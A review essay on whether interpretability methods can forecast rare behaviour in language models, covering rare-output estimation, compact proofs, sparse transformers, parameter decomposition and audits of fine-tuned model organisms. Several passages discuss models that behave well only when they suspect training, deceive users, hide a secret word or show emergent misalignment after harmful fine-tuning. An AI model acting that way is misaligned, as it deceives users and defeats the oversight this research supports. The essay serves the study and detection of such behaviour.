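Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the behaviours people worry about probably involve long stretches of generated text or interaction with the outside world, such as when a model forms a plan and carries it out. However, most methods that can quantify a network's behaviour deal with a single output.

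### Behaviour too rare for tests to find

Suppose a model does something dangerous on one query in ten million. If developers test it on 100,000 queries, the chance that they see the behaviour at least once is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^100,000 ≈ 1%.

If a model shows a certain failure about once in 10 million queries, users who send a billion queries should see it about 100 times. Developers would need to run about 30 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If they run 100,000 tests and see no failures, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. That rate would still allow about 30,000 failures in a billion queries.

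Testing works much better for common behaviour. If the model misbehaves on one query in 1,000, the same 100,000 tests will produce about 100 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%. Reading the network's internals would therefore add most to testing when a behaviour is serious but too rare to sample.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Wu and Hilton note that rare inputs can become much more common after release, especially if people search for prompts that get round a model's safeguards. If such a search made the dangerous queries 1,000 times as common, the expected number of failures would rise from 100 to 100,000.

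A model might also look for clues about whether it is in training and behave well only then. Wu and Hilton suggest defining a distribution of inputs so wide that anything the model could encounter after release has some probability, however small. One could then estimate how often the model does something catastrophic on those inputs. The definition of "catastrophic" would have to be strict enough that no model could satisfy it by accident, since such varied inputs will produce many strange outputs.

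### Proofs from the weights

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used their understanding of small transformers to prove a lower bound on each one's accuracy. They wanted proofs that take much less computation than running the network on every input.

Their main networks take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 as input and output the largest. Each has one attention head, 32 dimensions and no MLP layer. The researchers trained 151 of them, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so 60 gets about 40 times as much as 57.

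There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The researchers did not have to check them all, because attention takes a weighted average. Roughly speaking, a mixture of smaller numbers can't mislead the head more than the worst of those numbers would by itself. It is therefore enough to check inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and one other. Further simplifications reduce the work to checking pairs of numbers, but they also weaken the guarantee:

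| Method of proof | Approximate number of operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variation | 2 million | 34.9% |

Checking combinations of three numbers takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and it lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The last two rows differ because a proof can save work by finding the worst value of each part separately and adding them up, but different parts may reach their worst values on different inputs. The total then describes a case that never occurs. The correction reduces this problem by separating out the variation that the parts share.

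Gross and colleagues compared 102 methods of proof. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the network and gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, those based on more faithful explanations of the network gave stronger guarantees.

Their biggest obstacle was what they call structureless noise, the part of the weights that their explanation leaves out. The head's attention depends on a product of several matrices. This product consists almost entirely of one pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, and replacing the product with that pattern causes little error. But when the researchers simplified the matrices one by one and assumed that the leftovers combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short, understandable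 explanation for why such errors don't build up. Each layer of a deep network would add more of these leftovers.

Even the good proofs are far too weak to rule out rare failures. A proof that guarantees 95.3% accuracy allows errors on 4.7% of inputs, about 60 times these networks' true error rate. A proof would have to be almost exact to exclude a failure that happens once in ten million queries.

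### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with a typical one, which is also ARC's approach. A heuristic explanation is an argument for an estimate rather than a proof. It assumes quantities are independent unless someone finds a reason to think otherwise. For example, if one quantity averages 2 and another averages 3, the first estimate of their average product is 6. If we then discover they tend to rise together, with a covariance of 0.5, the estimate becomes 6.5. Leftovers that would ruin a proof do less damage to an estimate, because it treats them as noise that mostly cancels. However, the estimate can be badly wrong if the leftovers are related in a way nobody has noticed.

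Wu and Hilton, who worked at ARC, tried this on trained language models with one, two and four layers and 512 dimensions. They took eight kinds of artificial text, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, and asked how often the model would give a particular token the highest score as the next token. They chose tokens that get the highest score on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Each method could run the model 65,536 times. To find the true probabilities, they ran it about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text.

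Their method based on independence splits each activation vector, just before the model computes its scores, into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. Suppose the token gets the highest score only if both parts are unusual, and each is unusual on one input in 10,000. Among 65,536 inputs, each part will be unusual about six or seven times, but probably never both at once. Recombining the parts gives about 4.3 billion pairs, of which about 43 have two unusual parts, so the estimate is one in 100 million. The method works only if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

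The main alternative is importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common on purpose and then corrects for the change. If a phrase that triggers the event appears in one input in a million, we can put it into half the inputs and count each success as two millionths of a success. Wu and Hilton found that two versions of importance sampling did better than the independence method. The simpler version, which treats the tokens of the input separately, worked better on the smaller models, while the version that allows for interactions between tokens worked better on the larger ones. The independence method still clearly beat ordinary sampling, which would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

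Importance sampling requires finding inputs that cause the event, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but we can estimate the probability of that output as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the function as random. A dangerous behaviour with a well-hidden trigger could be similar, so ARC is still working on methods that don't search for examples.

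Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out a weakness in the comparison. Before scoring each method, Wu and Hilton adjusted its estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. This avoided infinite penalties for estimates of zero, but someone auditing a real model would not have those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero and needs no adjustment.

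They also replace the assumption of independence with a search in stages, which starts with many activation vectors, keeps those closest to producing the chosen token, creates variations of them and repeats. If a tenth of the vectors pass each stage, reaching the token after seven stages gives an estimate of one in ten million. The variations come from an approximate distribution of the model's activations, so some may be vectors that no text would produce.

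Which estimator is better depends on how heavily the score penalises overestimates and underestimates. Wu and Hilton's score penalises an estimate ten times too low almost five times as heavily as one ten times too high. The independence method does well on that score partly because it tends to overestimate rare probabilities. With roughly equal penalties, the search in stages did better in the one-layer and four-layer models, and the methods nearly tied in the two-layer model. A developer deciding whether to release a model would probably prefer a false alarm to a missed danger. But before either method could inform that decision, it would have to work on far larger models and on behaviour far more complicated than the choice of one token.

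### Estimating without running the network

ARC's newest algorithm estimates a network's average output without sampling. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) explain it for networks with random weights and test it against sampling in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The algorithm describes the distribution of the activations in each layer by a set of numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve.

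The algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and works through the network one operation at a time. Multiplying by a weight matrix W changes an average μ to Wμ and a covariance matrix Σ to WΣWᵀ. The nonlinear functions are harder, and the algorithm approximates them with polynomials. If the input to a ReLU follows a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1, the ReLU's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. We can calculate this without sampling, which would need about 340,000 runs for a typical error of 0.001.

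The tests used networks up to 256 neurons wide. For the same computation, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. Wu and colleagues prove that, at a fixed depth and for a small enough target error, the advantage grows in proportion to the width. They prove this for polynomial activation functions and expect it to extend to others, such as ReLU. Nobody knows whether a similar method can match sampling in very deep networks.

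The algorithm is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. The researchers used it to estimate how often a value in the network would exceed 3, and gave it about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error was still under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, and it beat every alternative tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

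These networks are untrained, and their inputs follow a bell curve. Tracking a few cumulants works well in a random network because each neuron adds up many nearly unrelated contributions, which may not be true after training. The researchers also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, and this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They think this may be because the estimates are reliable only before training changes the weights.

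To handle trained networks, the researchers propose separating the weights into a structured part, which training has selected, and a random remainder. They expect that finding the structure will probably require a record of how training went. They also conjecture that reasoning from a network's mechanisms can match any other way of estimating its behaviour, given such a record. If this is true, one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. The researchers call the conjecture bold, and their own results cover only its easiest cases. Real text adds another difficulty because nobody can write down its distribution as a formula.

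### What complexity theory proves

Some questions about networks may be too hard for any method to answer. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies this for MLPs. One of the problems in the paper is to find a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the network's output on its own. A network with just 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible sets of neurons, which is too many to try them all.

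Finding the smallest circuit is NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every case in a time polynomial in the size of the network would also solve a large class of famously difficult problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. If they are right, no fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one either. The problem stays hard for shallow networks. It is also hard to find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output, or a small set to patch.

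The difficulty also depends on whether the circuit has to work on one known input or on all possible inputs. We can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it. To show that it works on every input, we have to rule out failure on any of them, and Adolfi and colleagues prove that this version of the problem belongs to a class thought to be harder still. They think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set are often unfaithful on other inputs.

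Some easier problems have fast algorithms, such as finding a circuit that reproduces the output on a given input and at least one neuron that circuit needs. We could remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons left just before the change form such a circuit, and the neuron whose removal changes the output is one it needs. This takes at most one run per neuron, but the circuit may contain many neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automatic tools, which work in a similar way, succeed because they solve this easier problem.

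The theorems rule out a fast algorithm that works for every network, including networks designed to encode a difficult puzzle, but trained networks may not be among the hard cases. Programs that solve logical puzzles often work well in practice on problems that are NP-hard in general, and Adolfi and colleagues show how to translate the search for a circuit on known inputs into such a puzzle. They doubt that trained networks are much easier than the hard cases, because existing tools often find circuits that are unfaithful or too large, though those failures could also come from poor tools.

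Forecasting may not require solving these problems. A circuit twice as large as necessary can predict just as well as the smallest one, and ARC's estimates don't use circuits. The results are a good reason not to expect one method to find the ideal circuit in every network, but Adolfi and colleagues say these results should not stop people from trying to interpret networks.

### AI systems as readers

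The most hopeful reply to the problem of scale is that AI systems could analyze the network so that people don't have to. Cammarata already relied on AI tools for his audits, and Barez and colleagues treat automated interpretability as one of the field's six main research directions. An AI system could label parts, propose circuits, and design and continuously run experiments to tell rival explanations apart. It could also choose which combinations to test, much as a mechanic who hears a noise from the brakes doesn't inspect every pair of parts in the car.

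Each explanation may also make the next one easier. According to Sharkey and colleagues, a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning is that networks generalise by using the same computation for many cases. If so, researchers can reuse their explanation of a part wherever that part is active, and use it to narrow down what connected parts can be doing. Suppose the 34 million latents fell into 10,000 families whose members interact with other parts in the same way. There would then be about 50 million pairs of families to study, roughly a ten-millionth of the number of pairs of latents. Nobody has shown that features group together this neatly, though any network that generalises must have learned some structure of this kind.

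If an AI used to interpret a network mislabels an early feature, it may interpret everything downstream to fit the wrong label. Having a second copy of the same AI check the work won't help much if both make the same mistakes. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what we understand about them could widen as models grow. Using more capable AIs as interpreters may not close this gap, because they will often be larger and harder to interpret themselves.

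Compact proofs let researchers use explanations without trusting whoever wrote them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to turn an explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee becomes weaker but remains true. An AI system could therefore propose thousands of explanations, and people would only need to trust the program that checks them. For now, structureless noise limits the method to very small networks.

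Heuristic estimates may extend to larger networks, but they come with no such guarantee. We can check them by running the model when the behaviour is common, but this quickly becomes impractical for rare behaviour, where the estimates would be most useful. Wu and Hilton checked theirs by running a four-layer model billions of times. Doing the same for a large model carrying out long tasks would take far too much computation.

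## Networks and decompositions designed to be readable

The compact proofs were weakened mainly by the part of the weights that nobody could explain. Researchers can shrink that part by training a network with far fewer connections, or by dividing an ordinary network's weights into pieces that are easier to understand. With either method, they study something other than the raw weights of a normal model, so they have to show that they can still use it to predict what the model will do.

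### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with a dense network and kept fewer weights as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

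A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates, or channels, of the residual stream. This discourages the model from spreading one concept over many channels. It also gives the channels a special status, unlike in an ordinary transformer, because rotating the residual stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero. Leo Gao writes in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that weight sparsity is a very straightforward way to be sure a model has no interference weights.

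To see whether the models were easier to read, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task alone. The circuit's nodes are neurons, attention channels, and places where the model reads or writes a residual channel. The search leaves each node alone or freezes it at its average activation, and tries to find the fewest unfrozen nodes that reach a loss of 0.15, at which the right continuation typically gets a probability of about 86%.

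The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely reduced performance on its task.

### How one model closes a string

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model does this in two steps. In the first MLP layer, two neurons write to two residual channels at the position of the opening mark. One channel is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects that a string has started. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

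In layer 10, the first channel determines where an attention head attends, and the second determines what it copies. The last token always produces the same positive query, so the head attends to the opening quotation mark and copies the second channel's sign from there to the last token. A positive value makes the model write a double quotation mark, and a negative value a single one. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

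The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that somebody could find it without having the task in mind. They are less hopeful about a circuit that counts brackets, whose six channels have 283 connections, with another 1,217 belonging to parts they left out of their description. They also found that some nodes respond to things outside the task.

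*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models, but not for those in dense models.

### Predicting a mistake from a circuit

The bracket circuit is the best test of prediction. The model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. An attention channel detects opening brackets, and its head averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A later head compares the average with a threshold, and the model writes two closing brackets if the average is above it.

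Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.06. After 20 tokens, a flat list averages 1/20, or 0.05, and a nested list averages 2/20, or 0.10, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list runs to 50 tokens, its average drops to 0.04, and the model should wrongly close only one bracket. If an earlier comment adds five tokens, one of them an unmatched opening bracket, the flat list's average rises to 2/25, or 0.08, and the model should wrongly close two.

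Gao and colleagues found both mistakes in the full, unpruned model. This is predictive understanding on a small scale, because they used the mechanism to predict how the model would fail on inputs outside the task. But they chose those inputs because the circuit led them to expect failures there, so the result doesn't show how often such predictions would be wrong. They had also trained the network to be readable.

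### The cost, and bridges to ordinary models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar capability. For a fixed total number of parameters, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but a less capable model. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. But Gao and colleagues say it remains hard to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models interpretable, and they don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

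*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models that have more nonzero weights and predict steps in formal mathematical proofs. The models have about 416 million parameters. At the highest sparsity, 90%, roughly 42 million of these can be nonzero, but that is one weight in ten, far more than one in 1,000. The task is also narrow.

The complexity of the behaviour may limit this method more than the size of the model does. Commenting on Gao's announcement of the paper, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked how the method would scale to something like the goals and principles a model uses to make important decisions. He presumed this would involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect the circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large, and suggest that people might need automated tools to understand them.

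Since sparse models are unlikely to replace ordinary ones, the researchers also tried connecting the two. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a pair of maps called a bridge before each attention and MLP layer. One map turns dense activations into sparse ones, and the other does the reverse. During training, they also ran mixtures of the two models, such as some layers of one followed by the remaining layers of the other, and pushed the mixtures' output to match the dense model's.

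If the bridge between the sparse and dense models works, a change to a readable channel in the sparse model should have a matching change in the dense one. In a four-layer pair, the researchers gave the dense model a string that began with a double quotation mark. They moved the sparse model's quotation channel towards its value for a single quotation mark and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect in the expected direction.

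The researchers call these results preliminary. They predicted which way an intervention would push a dense model, but they did not use a sparse circuit to predict what an unaltered dense model would do on new inputs. No such test seems to have been published. The bracket circuit would suit one, which could check whether long lists also cause errors in a dense model bridged to the sparse one.

### Small circuits that do something else

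The pruning step also has problems. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the main result. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of the three tasks, and two of them did on the third. The circuits also looked easy to interpret. Drori then checked whether they matched what the full models did.

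In one check, the circuit had to follow a sentence opening such as "when rita went to the woods" with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. No model would have learned this nonsense task from stories, but pruning found circuits of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, with "she" and "he", needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can therefore build a behaviour out of a network's parts as well as find one that was already there.

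Some nodes also behaved differently in the circuit than in the full model. In one circuit, a node had a negative activation on female names, while in the full model it had a positive activation on male names. In another circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, although in the full model it attended strongly to the name. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes barely activated on words other than the name.

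The check most relevant to prediction used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person, Leo. If the two names always have different genders, a circuit can choose the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. Drori pruned only on sentences like this, then tested on sentences with two male or two female names, where the two rules give different answers.

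The full model completed 81% of these new sentences correctly, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun on the new sentences. Anyone who used one of those circuits to predict the model's output would have chosen the wrong pronoun nearly every time.

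Part of the reason may be the rescaling step before the output. If 50 nodes each add 0.1 towards the right answer and the whole vector has a length of 10, the push towards the answer after rescaling is 5/10, or 0.5. If pruning keeps two of those nodes and shrinks the vector to 0.4, the push is 0.2/0.4, which is also 0.5, so two nodes appear to have the same effect as 50. When Drori held the rescaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in another, so the rescaling does not fully explain the problem.

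Drori blames the pruning method and says the results have little bearing on sparse training itself. The results also don't apply directly to OpenAI's circuits, because Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average. Drori suspects that using averages would have given larger but more faithful circuits, with about 100 nodes even for choosing between "he" and "she". Gao and colleagues had already said that their test of faithfulness was imperfect. Their predictions about brackets are better supported, because they checked them on the full model.

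Someone working on parameter decomposition replied to the post, describing a similar problem in that field. In a large network, they wrote, one can nearly always find a set of important nodes whose effects cancel, so that removing them all still leaves the right answer. They recommended letting an adversary choose which of the supposedly unimportant nodes to remove, because if the circuit is right, removing any set of them should do little harm.

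### Splitting the weights of an ordinary network

Parameter decomposition leaves the network as it is and writes its weights as a sum of components. The network that computes |x| shows what this means. Its four weights, with the two input weights first, are (1, −1, 1, 1). We can write them as

(1, −1, 1, 1) = (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, −1, 0, 1).

The first component computes ReLU(x) and the second ReLU(−x). For a positive input, the first gives the right answer by itself, and we can remove any amount of the second without changing the output. The split (1, 0, 0, 1) + (0, −1, 1, 0) has the same sum but, unlike the first split, doesn't describe how the network works, because each component alone returns zero for every input and the network always needs both.

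*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) turned this idea into a training method called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which splits a network's weights into components. The components must add up to the original weights, the network should need only a few of them on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), APD estimates how much each component contributes to the output, keeps the highest-scoring ones across a batch of inputs, and trains the components so that the ones it keeps reproduce the network's behaviour.

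Every component in APD is as large as the network, so a thousand components take a thousand times the memory. The results also depend heavily on the training settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these components with smaller ones, each belonging to a single weight matrix:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ.

A subcomponent reads along the vector v_c and writes along u_c. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, it needs 2,000 numbers instead of a million. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which lets the method separate mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

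Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) also introduced a new way to decide which subcomponents matter. A second network gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 for each input. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, and training penalises any change in the output. The output should therefore stay the same whether a subcomponent with an importance of 0 is missing, partly present or fully present. SPD recovered the known mechanisms of toy models better than APD did, and it handled slightly larger models.

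### Ten thousand pieces of a language model

Removing pieces at random can miss rare combinations whose removal does damage. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds an adversary that searches for the most harmful combinations. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a token's score and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both would look unimportant in a simple test. An adversary would remove only one, changing the score by 3, so the method has to count both as important.

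The strict rule also prevents a form of cheating. A decomposition could have one component for each training example that reproduces the network's answer to it, plus a final component that makes everything add up to the original weights. Each example would then need only one component, but the components would form a lookup table that gives no information about new inputs. The adversary defeats this by switching on the other examples' components, which spoil the answer.

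The researchers applied the new method, VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices, not counting those that turn tokens into vectors and back, into pieces, about 10,000 of which were in use. On average, the model needs 205 of them for each token. The number of pieces in use hardly changed when the researchers varied the maximum from half to four times its original value, whereas the number of latents in comparable transcoders grew roughly in line with the maximum allowed.

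VPD can also describe attention that several heads share. One piece of the query matrix and one of the key matrix together make a whole layer attend to recent tokens. Removing the query piece greatly reduced that attention, while removing other query pieces barely changed it.

The copy is far from exact, though. The original model has a loss of 2.71 on new text. Keeping only the pieces that the method marks as important raises this to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff, which typically lowers the probability of the right token by 21–27%. The original model had a loss in that range after 8–12% of its training. An adversary that takes more steps than the one used in training can still find pieces that the method marks as unimportant but that matter in combination. After 160 steps, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions reached 25, whereas guessing uniformly among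 all the tokens would give a divergence below 11.

### Six pieces or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues first searched without an adversary and found six pieces behind this prediction. Four carry the femaleness of "princess" forward to the next word. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six pieces, the model gave "her" a probability of 0.895, more than the full model did. The six also produced "her" after "The lady lost".

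The six pieces can produce "her", but they are not the whole mechanism, because they don't suppress the other words that the rest of the network would make likely. When an adversary could restore any of the pieces left out, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. Including an adversary in the search increased the circuit to 150 pieces. Even then, the adversary could lower the probability to 0.443, and the researchers did not try to explain all 150 pieces.

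In their announcement, the researchers say this casts some doubt on circuits that other methods have found. Drori's results suggest the same. However, forecasting a network's behavior may not require a circuit that survives every adversary. The researchers accept that an adversary can exploit random noise in parts of the network that hardly matter, and they don't know how much robustness to demand.

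### Forecasts from the pieces

The decomposition did lead to one correct prediction about the original model. The model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547 after "v" in "< u , v". The pieces that fetch information about the opening bracket did not seem to depend on the comma, so the researchers tested whether the model would also predict a closing bracket straight after "u". It did, though with a lower probability of 0.119. The researchers had not used this position to find the circuit, but it came from the same short prompt.

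Even with low loss on new text, the decomposition does not let us predict the original model's answer before running it, because the network that determines which pieces matter takes the original model's activations as input. To make that prediction, we would need to know when each piece becomes important and how the pieces combine. The researchers say that their graphs show how information flows but not the functions that connect the pieces, and that they have not yet explained the full computation.

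They also used the pieces to predict the effect of an edit. One piece was active almost only on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They changed its output so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. A conventional fine-tuning method did better than the edit when it had 947 examples. With only ten, it caused less disturbance near the emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that they picked a favourable case, because the model seemed to have a small number of pieces devoted only to emoticons.

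In May 2026, the method's developers called it "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about" (LessWrong (Curated & Popular), 2026). A commenter on their announcement noted that the method would probably struggle to separate several circuits in the same layer if all of them were active on every token.

A later method, from *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), goes somewhat further. It splits all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 Small into 442,368 components. The method was tested on a circuit, described by researchers in 2022, that identifies the recipient in sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Removing one pair of components from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern that helps the model avoid repeating "John". This confirms that the pair matters for a known behaviour, but some other components still mix several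 mechanisms.

No published study seems to have used a decomposition to forecast a network's behavior on a varied set of new inputs and then counted how many forecasts were right. Drori's sentences with two names of the same gender would be good first inputs to test, because a circuit that has learned the wrong rule fails on them immediately.

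## Do internal findings forecast what deployed models do?

Researchers can often find something inside a model that fits what it has just done, but this doesn't show that they could have predicted the behaviour. In a fair test of forecasting, they should record the prediction before they see the behaviour and test it on inputs unlike those they studied. They should also count false alarms and compare their predictions with those from black-box testing, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, because internal analysis has to add something to justify the extra work.

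False alarms matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model deceives its user in one conversation in 1,000, and a warning sign appears in 90% of those conversations and in 1% of honest ones. In 100,000 conversations, the sign would appear in 90 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones, so only about 8% of the warnings would be correct. A study that looked only at the deceptive conversations would report a success rate of 90%.

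The bracket experiments of Li and colleagues and the price questions of Huang and colleagues meet much of this standard, but on small networks or narrow tasks. The olympiad competition run by Štefánik and colleagues applies it to harder tasks. It concerns whether a model that solves a problem still solves it after the problem is changed. The organisers test entries on 30 secret problems and plan to use at least eight models, which gives about 240 cases. The problems are new to the entrants, but every type of model in the secret test also appears in the public practice data.

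The main score is accuracy, which doesn't separate false alarms from missed failures. The organisers can also leave out cases that are not clear-cut. Each entry gets an hour on eight GPUs per problem. An obvious alternative to any interpretability method would be to spend that hour running the model on altered versions of the problem.

### Traces of training

Nobody knows for certain what hidden tendencies a commercial model has, so researchers often practise on model organisms, models they train to have a known peculiarity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 of them, built from seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents. Six had learned to give harmful advice, six to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one to express a love of cats.

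The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 random texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. The average difference pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. When the researchers added this difference to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model produced a pitch for high-growth stocks.

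An AI agent then had to describe what each model had learned. When given the activation differences, it did more than twice as well at identifying the broad objective as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as well at identifying specific details. This is a proper comparison with black-box testing, but every model organism had an objective to find, so the scores don't measure how often the agent would report one that wasn't there.

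The traces may also be an accident of how researchers build such models. If every training example is about cakes, adding a constant "cake" signal to the activations helps on all of them, and nothing in the training penalises it on other topics. Removing the average difference did make the models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated data, as this explanation implies. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, though it sometimes made the model learn its objective less well. A method that works on model organisms may therefore fail on commercial models, which learn from far more varied data.

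Training on risky financial advice also made the model misbehave on other subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to the same paper, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI showed that persona features, which represent the kind of character a model is playing, can control this effect. This is evidence that the features help produce the bad behaviour. To show that the features forecast it, researchers would have to measure them in newly trained models, predict which models will misbehave outside the subject of their training, and then test all the models, including those whose features look normal.

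### Turning activations into words

Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 produce words directly from an activation, without the separate labelling that the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) need. The more elaborate one comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, takes an activation vector h and writes a short text z about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the text and tries to recover the vector. Training minimises the average of

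|h − R(z)|²,

where R(z) is the reconstructed vector. If the reconstruction is good, the text must carry much of the information in the activation.

This objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. This keeps the explanations readable, but it may teach the verbalizer to write what a model could plausibly be thinking. The researchers acknowledge that this step introduces unknown biases. The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations, up from 30–40% after the first step.

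Paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French barely worsened the reconstruction, so the two copies were probably not exchanging a hidden code. The researchers also edited explanations to test whether the model's behaviour would change to match. They returned to the couplet about a carrot, this time with Claude Opus 4.6, and changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the explanation. They reconstructed a vector from each version and steered the model with the difference between the two. When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the researchers count the steering as successful only about half the time.

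The explanations also contain false statements about the model's input text, at a substantial rate that doesn't fall with training. For example, an explanation may name a particular king when the text only concerns his dynasty. Broad themes are more often right than details, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more often right than isolated ones. Researchers can check such statements against the text, but they have no comparable way to check a statement about what the model is planning.

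The other method, the Jacobian lens, is much simpler. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), asks which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer, the researchers compute

J = E[∂h_final / ∂h],

where h is the residual stream at that layer and h_final is the stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in h carries through the rest of the network, and E is an average over positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual last steps gives a ranked list of words. The J-space is the set of activations that one can build from a few of these word directions.

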